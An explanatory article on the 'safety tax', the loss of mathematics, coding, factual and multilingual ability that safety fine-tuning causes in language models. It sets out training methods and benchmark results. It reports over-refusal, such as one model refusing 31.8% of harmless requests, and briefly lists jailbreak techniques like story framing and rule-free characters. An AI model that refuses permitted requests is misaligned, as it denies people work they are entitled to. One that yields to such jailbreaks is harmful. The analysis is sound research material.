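# How safety fine-tuning erodes unrelated abilities in language models

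## What does safety fine-tuning change in a language model?

Safety fine-tuning is further training of a capable language model so that it refuses harmful requests or resists attempts to trick it into complying. Developers usually do it shortly before release. It generally makes the model refuse more of what it should, but it can also make the model worse at things unrelated to safety, such as mathematics, coding or recalling facts. This loss is called the safety tax. Jan Leike argued in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) that it gives customers who care about the lost ability a reason to switch to a less careful competitor's model. Most of the controlled experiments on the subject use open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, because outsiders can download and retrain them.

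### The stages of training

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining sets these numbers by training the model to predict the next token over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Pretraining gives the model nearly all of its knowledge but does not make it an assistant. Predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT.

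Instruction tuning narrows that gap. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and first trained GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations of good answers on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs, and the researchers used those rankings to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, they trained the first model to produce answers that the second scored highly. The contractors preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion.

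Many newer models then go through reasoning training, which teaches them to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports no obvious structural difference between reasoning models and ordinary chat models. Developers start from a good chat model and either train it to imitate long worked solutions or reward it when a simple program confirms that its final answer is right.

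In the standard account, safety training comes last, partly because reasoning training can undo earlier safety work. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. The reasoning model gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful test questions, compared with 16.7% for the chat model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this sequence is a simplification. DeepSeek, for example, used the final training stage of its reasoning model R1 to improve helpfulness and harmlessness while still refining its reasoning.

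### One training step

Every stage changes the weights in the same basic way, which a toy model can show. Suppose a model can begin its reply only with "Sure" or "Sorry". Its internal representation of a request is a pair of numbers. The first is 1 if the request mentions something dangerous, and the second is 1 if it asks how to do something. (Real models use thousands of numbers, and nobody assigns their meanings by hand.) The model multiplies the pair by two weights, 1 and −2, adds the results to get a score *s*, and refuses with probability σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). "How do I make nerve gas?" has the representation (1, 1), which gives a score of −1 and a 27% chance of "Sorry".

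Now train it on one safety example, in which the right opening is "Sorry". The loss measures how badly the model did: it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, here 1.31. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up. Here it is −0.73 for both. Training moves the weights against the gradient, a rule that Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write for safety training, in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, as

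$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the weights and η for the step size. With a step size of 1, the weights become 1.73 and −1.27. The chance of refusing the nerve gas request jumps to 61%, and the loss falls to 0.49.

But "How do I bake bread?" has the representation (0, 1). The step raised the model's chance of refusing it from 12% to 22%, even though the training data contained nothing about bread. The two requests share the second weight, so changing that weight for one also affected the other. The damage here is over-refusal, in which the model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. In a real model, weights that help produce refusals may also help solve equations.

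### What the training methods optimize

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate given answers. For a prompt *x* and a target answer *y*, it minimizes −log π(*y*|*x*), where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model assigns to the answer given the prompt. This is the toy example's loss, summed over every token of the answer.

Reinforcement learning needs no target answer. The model writes its own, something scores it with a reward *r*, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective includes a brake:

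$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

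The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. The toy model's single step moved it by 0.26 on the nerve gas request and by 0.04 on the bread request. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started, at least on the training prompts, but its effect on other prompts is less certain.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred (*y*₊) and one rejected (*y*₋). In the InstructGPT recipe such comparisons train a separate reward model, and a poor reward model can spoil everything downstream, a weakness that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives as the motive for skipping it. The shortcut rests on a piece of algebra, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. For any reward, the model that best satisfies the objective above has a known form:

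$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Turned around, this expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one compares two answers to it. What remains is a loss that needs no reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-|x)}\right)$$

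The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* and found that it matched or outperformed existing reinforcement learning methods with almost no hyperparameter tuning.

The methods also differ in where their training answers come from. Reinforcement learning is normally on-policy, meaning it trains the model on answers the model has just produced. SFT usually trains the model to imitate text written by people or another model, and DPO typically uses pairs of answers collected beforehand.

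### Safety examples, and what they teach

The simplest safety training example is a harmful request paired with a refusal. For a reasoning model, the developer must also decide what goes in the chain of thought, and Huang and colleagues compared two choices. In their own dataset, DirectRefusal, the reasoning is always the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a short apology. The other dataset, SafeChain, has long reasoning that varies with the request. In one example, a request for classified details of FBI investigations is followed by several paragraphs of reasoning about why someone might ask, the relevant law and the possible harm, and then a polite refusal. For DPO, the developer would also add a compliant answer to each request, labeled as the rejected response.

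A small amount of safety fine-tuning is enough to change a model. Huang and colleagues made five passes over 1,000 examples, which took about ten minutes on eight H200 chips for DirectRefusal.

Teaching a model to refuse a plainly worded harmful request is easier than teaching it to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get past the refusal. A jailbreak might wrap the request in a story, spread it over several innocent-looking questions, or assign the model a character who has no rules. Other attacks hide instructions in a document that the model has to read. Training for robustness therefore has to include both disguised requests and harmless prompts that resemble them, or the model may learn to refuse anything that looks odd. Huang and colleagues measured safety as the share of harmful answers to 1,000 ordinary harmful questions, so a model can do very well on their test and still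 be vulnerable to jailbreaks.

### Measuring the tax

Sun and colleagues define the tax as a score before minus a score after:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{before}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{after}})$$

Here Φ is the score on a general test, which should be unrelated to safety when measuring a safety tax. A positive tax is a loss in score. The tax can also be negative, since alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores, as Leike noted.

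The measured loss from safety training depends on the baseline. After training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B's average on three mathematics and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, a loss of 30.9 points. The Qwen chat model that preceded the reasoning training scored 40.8%, so using it as the baseline would give a loss of only 8.3 points. The first figure is the right one for measuring the effect of the safety training.

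Leike also proposed measuring the tax by how much extra computing the aligned model needs when in use to recover its old score. If it has to write two answers and keep the better one every time, the tax is 100%. Few experiments report the tax this way, though a company choosing between models might find it more useful than a benchmark difference because computing is easier to convert into money.

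The wider term, "alignment tax", covers the drawbacks of any alignment training. Wiktionary's earliest citation is an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, though people often trace the term to Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell and colleagues, 2021). Christiano meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is merely competent. In a comment on Christiano's post of the slides, *AI alignment landscape* (2019), Rohin Shah described it as the extra technical cost of safety. Askell and colleagues measured it in language models given a prompt that encouraged good behaviour, and in models trained to act as if that prompt were always present. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the term to losses on tasks such as reading comprehension and French-to-English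 translation after fine-tuning on human feedback. Huang and colleagues use "safety tax" for the trade-off they saw in reasoning models.

### Why a frontier

A tax figure doesn't measure how much safer the model became. Training on SafeChain lowered s1.1-32B's accuracy by only 7.1 points, against 30.9 for DirectRefusal, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time, against 0.8%, so neither dataset is better on both measures. Researchers therefore plot each trained model as a point, with safety on one axis and ability on the other. The Pareto frontier is the set of points where no available model is better on one axis without being worse on the other. A remedy is worth having if it pushes this frontier outward. A remedy that only moves the model along the frontier, for example by training for fewer steps, regains ability by giving up safety.

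Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, derives a shape for this curve. The derivation assumes that safety and an ability each correspond to a direction in the space of internal representations, with an angle α between them, and that training can shift the representation by at most a distance *B*. The largest safety gain Δ_S for a given change in ability Δ_C is then

$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

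At 90 degrees the two directions are independent, and the model can get the full safety gain *B* without losing any ability. At 120 degrees, with *B* = 1, the directions partly oppose each other. The model can gain 0.87 of safety with no loss of ability, but gaining the last 0.13 lowers ability by half a unit. If real models behave similarly, they lose most of the ability in the last stretch towards near-perfect refusal.

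At an angle of zero, the formula reduces to Δ_S = Δ_C, so safety and ability rise together. Young describes this as the case of unavoidable trade-off, which seems wrong, because the severe trade-off occurs near 180 degrees. The theory is a neat way to think about the problem, but Young presents its fit with earlier experiments as illustration rather than as evidence.

### Forgetting

Neural networks could lose old abilities while learning new ones long before safety fine-tuning existed. The review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes an experiment from *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks* (McCloskey and Cohen, 1989), in which a small network learned to add. The network first trained on the 17 single-digit additions that involve a one, until it got all of them right. It then trained on the 17 that involve a two. Its accuracy on the old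 sums fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

People also forget, but in comparable experiments with word pairs they forgot gradually. A network's abrupt loss of earlier skills when it trains on something new is called catastrophic forgetting. The suspected cause was the toy model's problem on a larger scale. A network stores everything in one set of weights, which lets it generalize but also causes new learning to overwrite old. Designers therefore have to make a network sensitive to new input without letting that input destroy what it has already learned, which French calls the stability–plasticity problem. Freezing the weights would preserve every old skill but would also prevent the model from learning to refuse requests.

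Decades later, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still describes deep networks as almost completely lacking the human ability to keep learning without catastrophic forgetting. But a modern language model is very different from a network trained on 17 sums. French's review includes work in which pretraining on samples from a highly regular domain eliminated the interference. Language models go through a vast amount of pretraining before safety training, which may partly explain why they tend to lose only part of an ability.

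Sun and colleagues treat safety training as a new case of the old problem of models losing earlier abilities during later training, with the complication that both the data and the objective change from one stage to the next. They caution that this may not explain all of the measured loss, because poorly chosen data, badly calibrated refusals, training settings and the quirks of particular benchmarks can also add to it.

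## Which abilities suffer, and by how much?

Losses from safety fine-tuning have ranged from nothing to nearly two-thirds of a model's score on an unrelated test. In some experiments, performance has dropped sharply on multi-step reasoning and in languages the model already handled poorly. Code and instruction following seem to hold up better, although researchers have tested them less. The same model can lose 30 points or almost none depending on the safety data and the training method, so a reported loss is hard to interpret without a description of both.

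### Mathematics and science

Huang and colleagues used SFT to train all of s1.1-32B's weights on safety examples alone and compared its scores on three tests before and after. The 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, has 30 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, most of them easier. GPQA has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that require PhD-level knowledge. Each has four options, so guessing earns about 25%.

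| | Qwen chat model | s1.1-32B before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 40.0% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| GPQA | 40.4% | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
| MATH-500 | 65.2% | 91.6% | 48.8% | 87.4% |
| Average | 40.8% | 63.4% | 32.5% | 56.3% |
| Harmful answers | 16.7% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |

After training on DirectRefusal, the model scored below the original chat model on all three tests, so this training more than cancelled the benefit of the reasoning training. The GPQA result is also worse than it looks, because the model lost more than two-thirds of its margin over guessing. We can't tell from the scores whether the model became bad at mathematics or just began to cut its reasoning short, as every DirectRefusal example does after one sentence.

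The 7.1-point average loss from SafeChain training is less certain. The average gives the 30 AIME problems as much weight as the 500 in MATH-500, so s1.1-32B's drop from 12 solved AIME problems to nine accounts for almost half of the loss. The drop on MATH-500, from 458 correct answers to 437, is harder to attribute to chance.

Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. DirectRefusal lowered the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by 15.2 points and that of LIMO-32B by 14.6, and nearly eliminated harmful answers from both. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by only one point, or two questions, but the model still gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time, compared with 50.7% before. LIMO-32B lost 8.1 points with SafeChain and became no safer, as its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

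Huang and colleagues concluded from these results that the trade-off seems unavoidable, at least when safety training follows reasoning training. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) contradict this in *SafeChain*. They fine-tuned two reasoning models on a dataset they created, also called SafeChain, and reported that both became safer and kept their performance on six mathematics and coding benchmarks.

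The two experiments differed, though. Huang and colleagues used a sample of 1,000 plainly worded harmful requests from the dataset. They also point out that a DeepSeek reasoning model wrote SafeChain's answers, and conjecture that a model loses less ability when the training text resembles its own. The one-point loss in their DeepSeek model fits that conjecture and is close to what Jiang and colleagues reported. So the disagreement may be mainly about what happens when a model trains on another model's reasoning.

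A more recent experiment improved safety with little loss of ability, but its first attempt reduced ability and left safety almost unchanged. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model that got 93.0% of 200 mathematics problems right. They first used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, on 1,000 prompts. Accuracy fell to 88.0%, while the share of unsafe responses fell only from 15.4% to 15.2%.

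Latif and colleagues then tried evolution strategies, which need no gradients. At each step, the method makes 30 copies of the model with random noise added to the weights, scores each copy's answers, and moves the weights towards the noise that produced the better answers. They added a pull back towards the original weights and used only 30 prompts, half of them harmless. Unsafe responses fell to 9.9% and accuracy fell to 92.5%, which is one more wrong answer out of 200.

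Each method had a single training run, and the two used different amounts of data, so the comparison doesn't establish that evolution strategies are better. This model's safety gain was also modest, well short of the near-perfect refusal that DirectRefusal produced. If Young's curve from the previous section is right, early gains in safety harm other abilities less than later ones do.

### Code

Researchers usually test coding ability by having a model write short programs and then running them. In HumanEval, the model writes Python functions from descriptions, and in MBPP it writes small, beginner-level programs. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are stricter versions that run many more tests on each program.

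*PurpCode* (2025) describes safety training meant to make a coding model write secure code and refuse to help with cyberattacks. The model first learned a set of safety rules and then went through reinforcement learning. Its HumanEval+ score rose by 3% and its MBPP+ score fell by 3%. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so the gain is a handful of programs. The two results show no sign of a substantial loss in coding ability.

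These tests don't cover security, which is often tested without checking whether the program works. A model could therefore look safer because it writes programs that do less. *PurpCode* reports something like this for SafeCoder, an earlier training recipe for secure code. SafeCoder improved the original model's results on two security benchmarks but reduced its performance by a factor of 2.4 on CWEval, which requires code to be both secure and functional.

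An older paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), even found a benefit. Models already fine-tuned on code became better at programming after training on human preferences for helpful and harmless conversation, presumably because they became better at following instructions. The evidence on code is therefore fairly reassuring, but none of it comes from training on bare refusals like those in DirectRefusal, so we don't know how much a coding model would lose from such training.

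### Factual recall and instruction following

MMLU, the most common test of general knowledge, has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary facts to professional law and medicine. PopQA has short questions without answer options about people, places and creative works, many of them obscure. IFEval tests instruction following with requests whose conditions a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas.

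The cleanest comparison comes from *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), the report on an openly documented family of models. They ran SFT on an 8-billion-parameter model twice, once with their full training data and once without the safety examples. The two versions scored about the same on most skills other than safety, in tests that included the three just described as well as mathematics and code. This isolates the effect of the safety data better than comparing one model before and after training. But most of the full training data was not about safety, so the model was also trained on mathematics and instruction following while it learned to refuse.

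Used alone, the same safety data can affect models very differently. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, used SFT to train four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on harmful requests paired with safe answers written by GPT-4o. On the English questions of a multilingual MMLU, Qwen3-8B rose from 74.4% to 75.8%, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct slipped from 73.7% to 71.6%. Llama-2-7B-chat dropped from 40.5% to 33.0%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 62.5% to 28.3%, barely better than guessing.

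Lost knowledge probably doesn't explain all of that collapse. After the training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 5% on the German and French versions of the questions. Random guessing would score 25%, so Llama must have failed to give a recognizable answer most of the time.

Huang and colleagues give another example of failed recall. They asked s1.1-32B for the Spanish "f word", which their test set counts as a harmful question. Before safety training, the model reasoned for several hundred words and reached a correct answer. After training on SafeChain, it didn't refuse, but it no longer got the answer right. This is only one question, but here the training made the model less capable without making it safer.

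### Other languages

Most safety data is in English, and fine-tuning on it might weaken a model's abilities in other languages. There is little direct evidence on this. Qin and colleagues ran the closest experiments, reporting scores for each language, but their safety data included Chinese, Arabic and Bengali as well as English.

They used two tests. They ran MMMLU, a professional translation of MMLU, in 15 languages. MGSM has 250 grade-school math word problems, written in one language and translated by people into ten others. The table gives averages over all languages, along with results from MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages. A MultiJail response counts as a failure if it is unsafe or incoherent.

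| Model | Test | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MMMLU | 58.3% | 50.6% | 58.0% |
| | MGSM | 63.9% | 53.0% | 62.9% |
| | MultiJail failures | 20.3% | 15.6% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | MMMLU | 64.7% | 59.2% | 65.2% |
| | MGSM | 64.9% | 73.4% | 65.4% |
| | MultiJail failures | 21.7% | 17.1% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MMMLU | 48.2% | 17.7% | 41.5% |
| | MGSM | 56.0% | 20.8% | 53.1% |
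| | MultiJail failures | 21.2% | 8.5% | 8.4% |

Thai and Bengali account for about three-quarters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average loss on MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, after SFT. The model's score fell from 76.8% to 25.2% in Thai and from 66.4% to 29.2% in Bengali, while its English score went from 90.0% to 91.2%. Bengali was one of the four languages in the safety data and Thai was not, so including a language in the training did not protect it.

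DPO did much less harm, but it too could damage performance in other languages while barely affecting English. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 0.9 points on MMMLU questions in English, 19.1 in Swahili and 17.6 in Yoruba, so a developer who tested only in English would have seen almost no decline.

The Llama results also suggest that making a model safer need not make it less able. SFT used the same safe answers that DPO trained the model to prefer, and the two methods reduced MultiJail failures to practically the same level. Yet SFT lowered the MMMLU score by 30.5 points and DPO by 6.6. Qin and colleagues' own method did better than either. It trains the model on its own answers, guided by a frozen copy that also gets the request in English and an instruction to reason in English. Failures fell to 2.0%, while the MMMLU score stayed at 48.2% and the MGSM score rose to 58.1%. But when they gave the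 frozen copy a ready-made refusal instead, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMMLU score fell to 18.6%. The same change caused no loss in Qwen3-8B.

Qwen3-8B's large gain on MGSM after SFT probably reflects better-formatted answers rather than better mathematics. Before the training, its reported score was 84.4% in Spanish and only 51.6% in English, which is implausible for a model that is stronger in English on MMMLU. Many of its English solutions probably didn't end in a form that the test could score. Safety training raised the English score to 92.8%, and English, Chinese and Japanese together accounted for most of the average improvement. The Swahili score fell from 31.2% to 23.2%.

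#### Answering in the right language

A model can also stop using a language it still knows. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) defines language confusion as an abrupt, unexpected switch into the wrong language. This can happen even when the user has asked for a particular language, and it is especially common in models trained mostly on English.

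Fine-tuning only on English data can make a model worse at replying in the right language. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) tested this on the base version of Command R, Cohere's multilingual model. Given prompts in various languages, the base model replied entirely in the right language 86.2% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on English instructions lowered this to 77.8%, and English preference tuning lowered it further, to 74.3%. When multilingual examples made up a tenth of the supervised fine-tuning data, the figure was 98.3%.

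The English training did, however, make the model better at replying in another language when an English prompt asked for it. The base model did this 1.1% of the time and the English-tuned model 78.3%. The tuned model could evidently still write in those languages, even though it had become worse at matching the user's language without being told to.

Released models show larger changes. Across six Asian and Middle Eastern languages, the base version of Llama 3 70B replied in the right language 94.7% of the time, and the chat version only 12.1%. The problem was evidently fixable, since the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B reached 99.0% on a wider set of languages.

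These experiments concern general instruction data, and they don't separate the effect of safety examples from that of the rest of the training. A safety dataset of English refusals might well push a model towards English in the same way, particularly when it refuses.

#### Lost ability and weak safety

Papers on multilingual safety mostly examine models that refuse a harmful request in English but comply with it in another language. In these cases, safety training has failed to carry over between languages. A model can have this problem without a safety tax, or a safety tax without this problem.

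Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, translated 200 harmful English requests into 60 languages and tested them on several open models. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct complied with none of the English requests and 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct complied with 13.0% in English and 5.3% in translation, so English isn't always the safest language. These results compare languages in finished models, so they don't show how safety training affected the models' other abilities.

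The same paper measured over-refusal with harmless requests built on the same templates. GPT-OSS-20B almost never complied with a harmful request but refused 31.8% of the harmless ones. The true rate may be lower, because human reviewers agreed only 65% of the time that a "harmless" request was harmless.

Weak ability can also be mistaken for weak safety. Qin and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B failed 94.9% of the Swahili prompts in MultiJail before their safety training. In one example, it repeated a meaningless Swahili phrase. After one version of the training, it still failed 63.8% of the prompts. But only 6.7% of its responses were unsafe, while 57.1% were incoherent or irrelevant, so the model needed better Swahili more than it needed more safety training.

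### Does the loss shrink in larger models?

The best-known evidence that large models keep their other abilities after safety fine-tuning comes from Bai and colleagues. They used human feedback on helpfulness and harmlessness to train models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The small models got worse on a wide range of tests. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples, and did as well as before when it contained a few.

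OpenAI found a similar result in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On the multiple-choice parts of a large set of exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before reinforcement learning from human feedback and 74.0% after it. But the model's confidence in an answer closely matched its chance of being right before post-training, and much less closely afterwards.

Both results reflect an entire training programme, of which safety was one part. Learning to follow instructions tends to raise test scores, which could hide a loss caused by the safety data. The results are good evidence that a developer can release a safer model with no net loss on such tests, but weaker evidence that the safety training itself caused no loss.

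Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, provide a more direct comparison across model sizes. As a baseline for their own technique, they applied MPO, an existing multilingual safety method, to seven small models. MPO is related to DPO and uses the model's preference for safe answers in English to guide its answers in other languages. The scores below are averages over several languages.

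| Model | MGSM before | MGSM after | M-MMLU before | M-MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 7.8% | 4.8% | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 21.0% | 19.4% | 41.6% | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.5% | 23.1% | 41.6% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.0% | 36.6% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.0% | 38.4% | 49.4% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.6% | 19.6% | 26.5% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.8% | 33.7% | 37.1% | 36.9% |

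In mathematics, the three smallest Qwen models got worse and the two largest improved, the same pattern that Bai and colleagues saw. Neither Llama model got worse, even at 1 billion parameters. In general knowledge, measured with a multilingual MMLU, the Qwen models' losses instead grew with size, from almost nothing at half a billion parameters to 2.2 points at 7 billion.

The gains in mathematics also deserve some suspicion. Qin and colleagues also applied MPO to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and its MGSM score fell slightly, from 63.9% to 63.0%. Their starting score was about twice the 32.0% that Liang and colleagues recorded, so the two teams evidently ran the test differently. When a starting score is low, it can improve more because of changes in the form of the answers than because of better mathematics.

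Large models can also lose abilities when they are trained badly. s1.1-32B lost 42.8 points on MATH-500 after training on DirectRefusal, while the much smaller VibeThinker-3B became safer and solved only one fewer problem in 200. But the training was very different in the two cases. Huang and colleagues used only harmful requests, and their initial step size was 2.5 times the largest that Qin and colleagues tried on their models. They reported no runs with a smaller step, so the step size may explain some of the damage. Isolating the effect of model size would require training small and large models of one family on the same safety data, tuning the settings for each, and comparing them at the same level of safety.

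Outsiders can't do the calculation for the largest commercial models. A system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model, usually lists the finished model's scores on safety and ability tests but not its scores just before safety training. The GPT-4 comparison is unusual in giving both figures, but its starting point was the model before any human feedback, rather than the model just before it learned to refuse.

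## Is the lost ability erased or only hidden?

A model can score lower on a test and still have the skill being tested. It may refuse the question, stop reasoning too soon, or answer in a form that the test can't score. Even when its answers are wrong, its weights may still store the knowledge needed to answer correctly, and a different prompt or brief training can bring the skill back. Researchers call this spurious forgetting, because the ability is hidden rather than erased. Developers need to know which kind of loss has occurred, since a hidden ability should be much easier to restore than an erased one.

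In controlled experiments on fairly small models, the sudden early drop in an ability was mostly due to the ability being hidden, while real erasure happened more slowly. But the models in those experiments were trained on new facts or on a narrower range of text. The experiments didn't measure how refusal training affects mathematics or code, so applying their results to the safety tax takes some guesswork.

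### Lower scores without forgetting

Over-refusal can lower a model's score even if the model has lost no knowledge, because most tests count a refusal as a wrong answer. A model that knows the answers to 70% of the questions but refuses a random 10% of all questions will score about 63%. Anyone with the model's answers can check for this by counting the refusals. The effect probably varies by subject. A GPQA question about toxins could look dangerous, while an AIME problem about triangles shouldn't, although a model trained only on refusals might refuse that too.

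DeepSeek's R1 may be a real example of knowledge hidden by refusals. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists the model's scores at several points in training. During the final stage, which trained it to be helpful and harmless, its score on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, fell from 66.9% to 63.7%. Its score on the English SimpleQA rose from 24.9% to 30.1%, and it also improved on two other Chinese tests, so it hadn't become worse at Chinese or at recalling facts in general. New refusals on Chinese topics could account for the drop if R1 refused about 5% of the questions it used to get right. But the scores alone don't distinguish refusals from mistakes.

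A reasoning model can also lose points by reasoning too briefly. If DirectRefusal's one-sentence reasoning carries over to mathematics, accuracy will fall even though the model can still do each step of the solution. R1-Zero, a sibling of DeepSeek's R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024 as its reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It also came to use words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often. The longer reasoning may not have caused the whole improvement, but a model that stopped checking its work this way would probably get many more problems wrong.

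Safety data with longer reasoning seems to do less harm, as Huang and colleagues found with SafeChain. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained smaller versions of R1 on 15,000 safety examples with reasoning written by R1, and reported that the models kept their reasoning ability. But length may not be the reason, because those models had first learned to reason from text that R1 wrote, so the safety data was already close to their own style. A more direct test of whether the lost ability is only hidden would be to start a safety-trained model's answer with a few lines of correct working and see whether it can finish the problem.

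Llama-3-8B-Instruct's worse-than-guessing scores in German and French suggest that the form of an answer can matter as much as its content. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced a similar effect that raised a score. They asked OLMo 2 1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, to complete sentences stating 422 facts, and it got 54 wrong. In 47 of those cases, the model already ranked the right answer above every other possible answer, but it ranked something that wasn't an answer even higher. After about 30 steps of training on unrelated facts, in sentences where the answer always came straight away, its accuracy rose from 87% to about 93%. All the newly correct answers were among those 47. Safety training that made a model less likely to give a bare answer could presumably lower its score in the same way.

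### Testing for a hidden ability

When a model attempts a question in the right format but gets it wrong, the simplest test is to try another prompt. For example, the English-tuned Command R could still write in another language when an English prompt asked for it. Palit and colleagues also cite *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) as evidence that a different prompt can restore lost abilities. If a new prompt works without giving away the answer or teaching the task, the ability must still be in the weights. The ability may still be there even if the new prompt fails, because another prompt might have worked.

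Another test is to retrain the model briefly on a few examples of the old task and see whether its performance jumps. But the model may learn the skill from scratch during retraining. Experimenters can check for this by testing the model on questions that the retraining examples don't help to answer, and by giving the same examples to a model that never had the skill. The first check works well for isolated facts, since learning one person's birthday reveals nothing about anyone else's. It is harder to apply to mathematics, where ten worked solutions might well help with the eleventh problem.

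Researchers can also look inside the model with a probe, usually a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information, such as the subject of a sentence, from the model's internal activations. Palit and colleagues note that probes often recover old tasks that a network's outputs no longer solve. But a probe may pick up information that the model no longer uses, so a successful probe is weaker evidence that the ability survives than getting the model to answer correctly again.

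### A loss within 150 steps

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ran the retraining test on invented people, so they knew which facts their model had seen. They generated 200,000 people with six attributes each, including a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a new language model first on statements about 100,000 of these people, then on questions and answers about the same people, and finally on questions about 20,000 people it had never encountered.

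Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of training on the new task. The model had originally trained on those people for 80,000 steps, so it seemed unlikely that the facts had disappeared so quickly. To check, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in its training, trained each copy once through half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of the new task still scored 96%.

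The retraining data didn't contain the facts in the test, so the model must have kept them all along. The two accuracy figures aren't quite comparable, because the 10% requires only the first token of an answer to be right, while the 96% requires the whole answer. This strengthens the result, since the recovered score met the stricter standard. A bigger limitation is that the retraining used half of the old questions, which covered about 50,000 people, so the experiment doesn't show that a handful of examples would bring the facts back.

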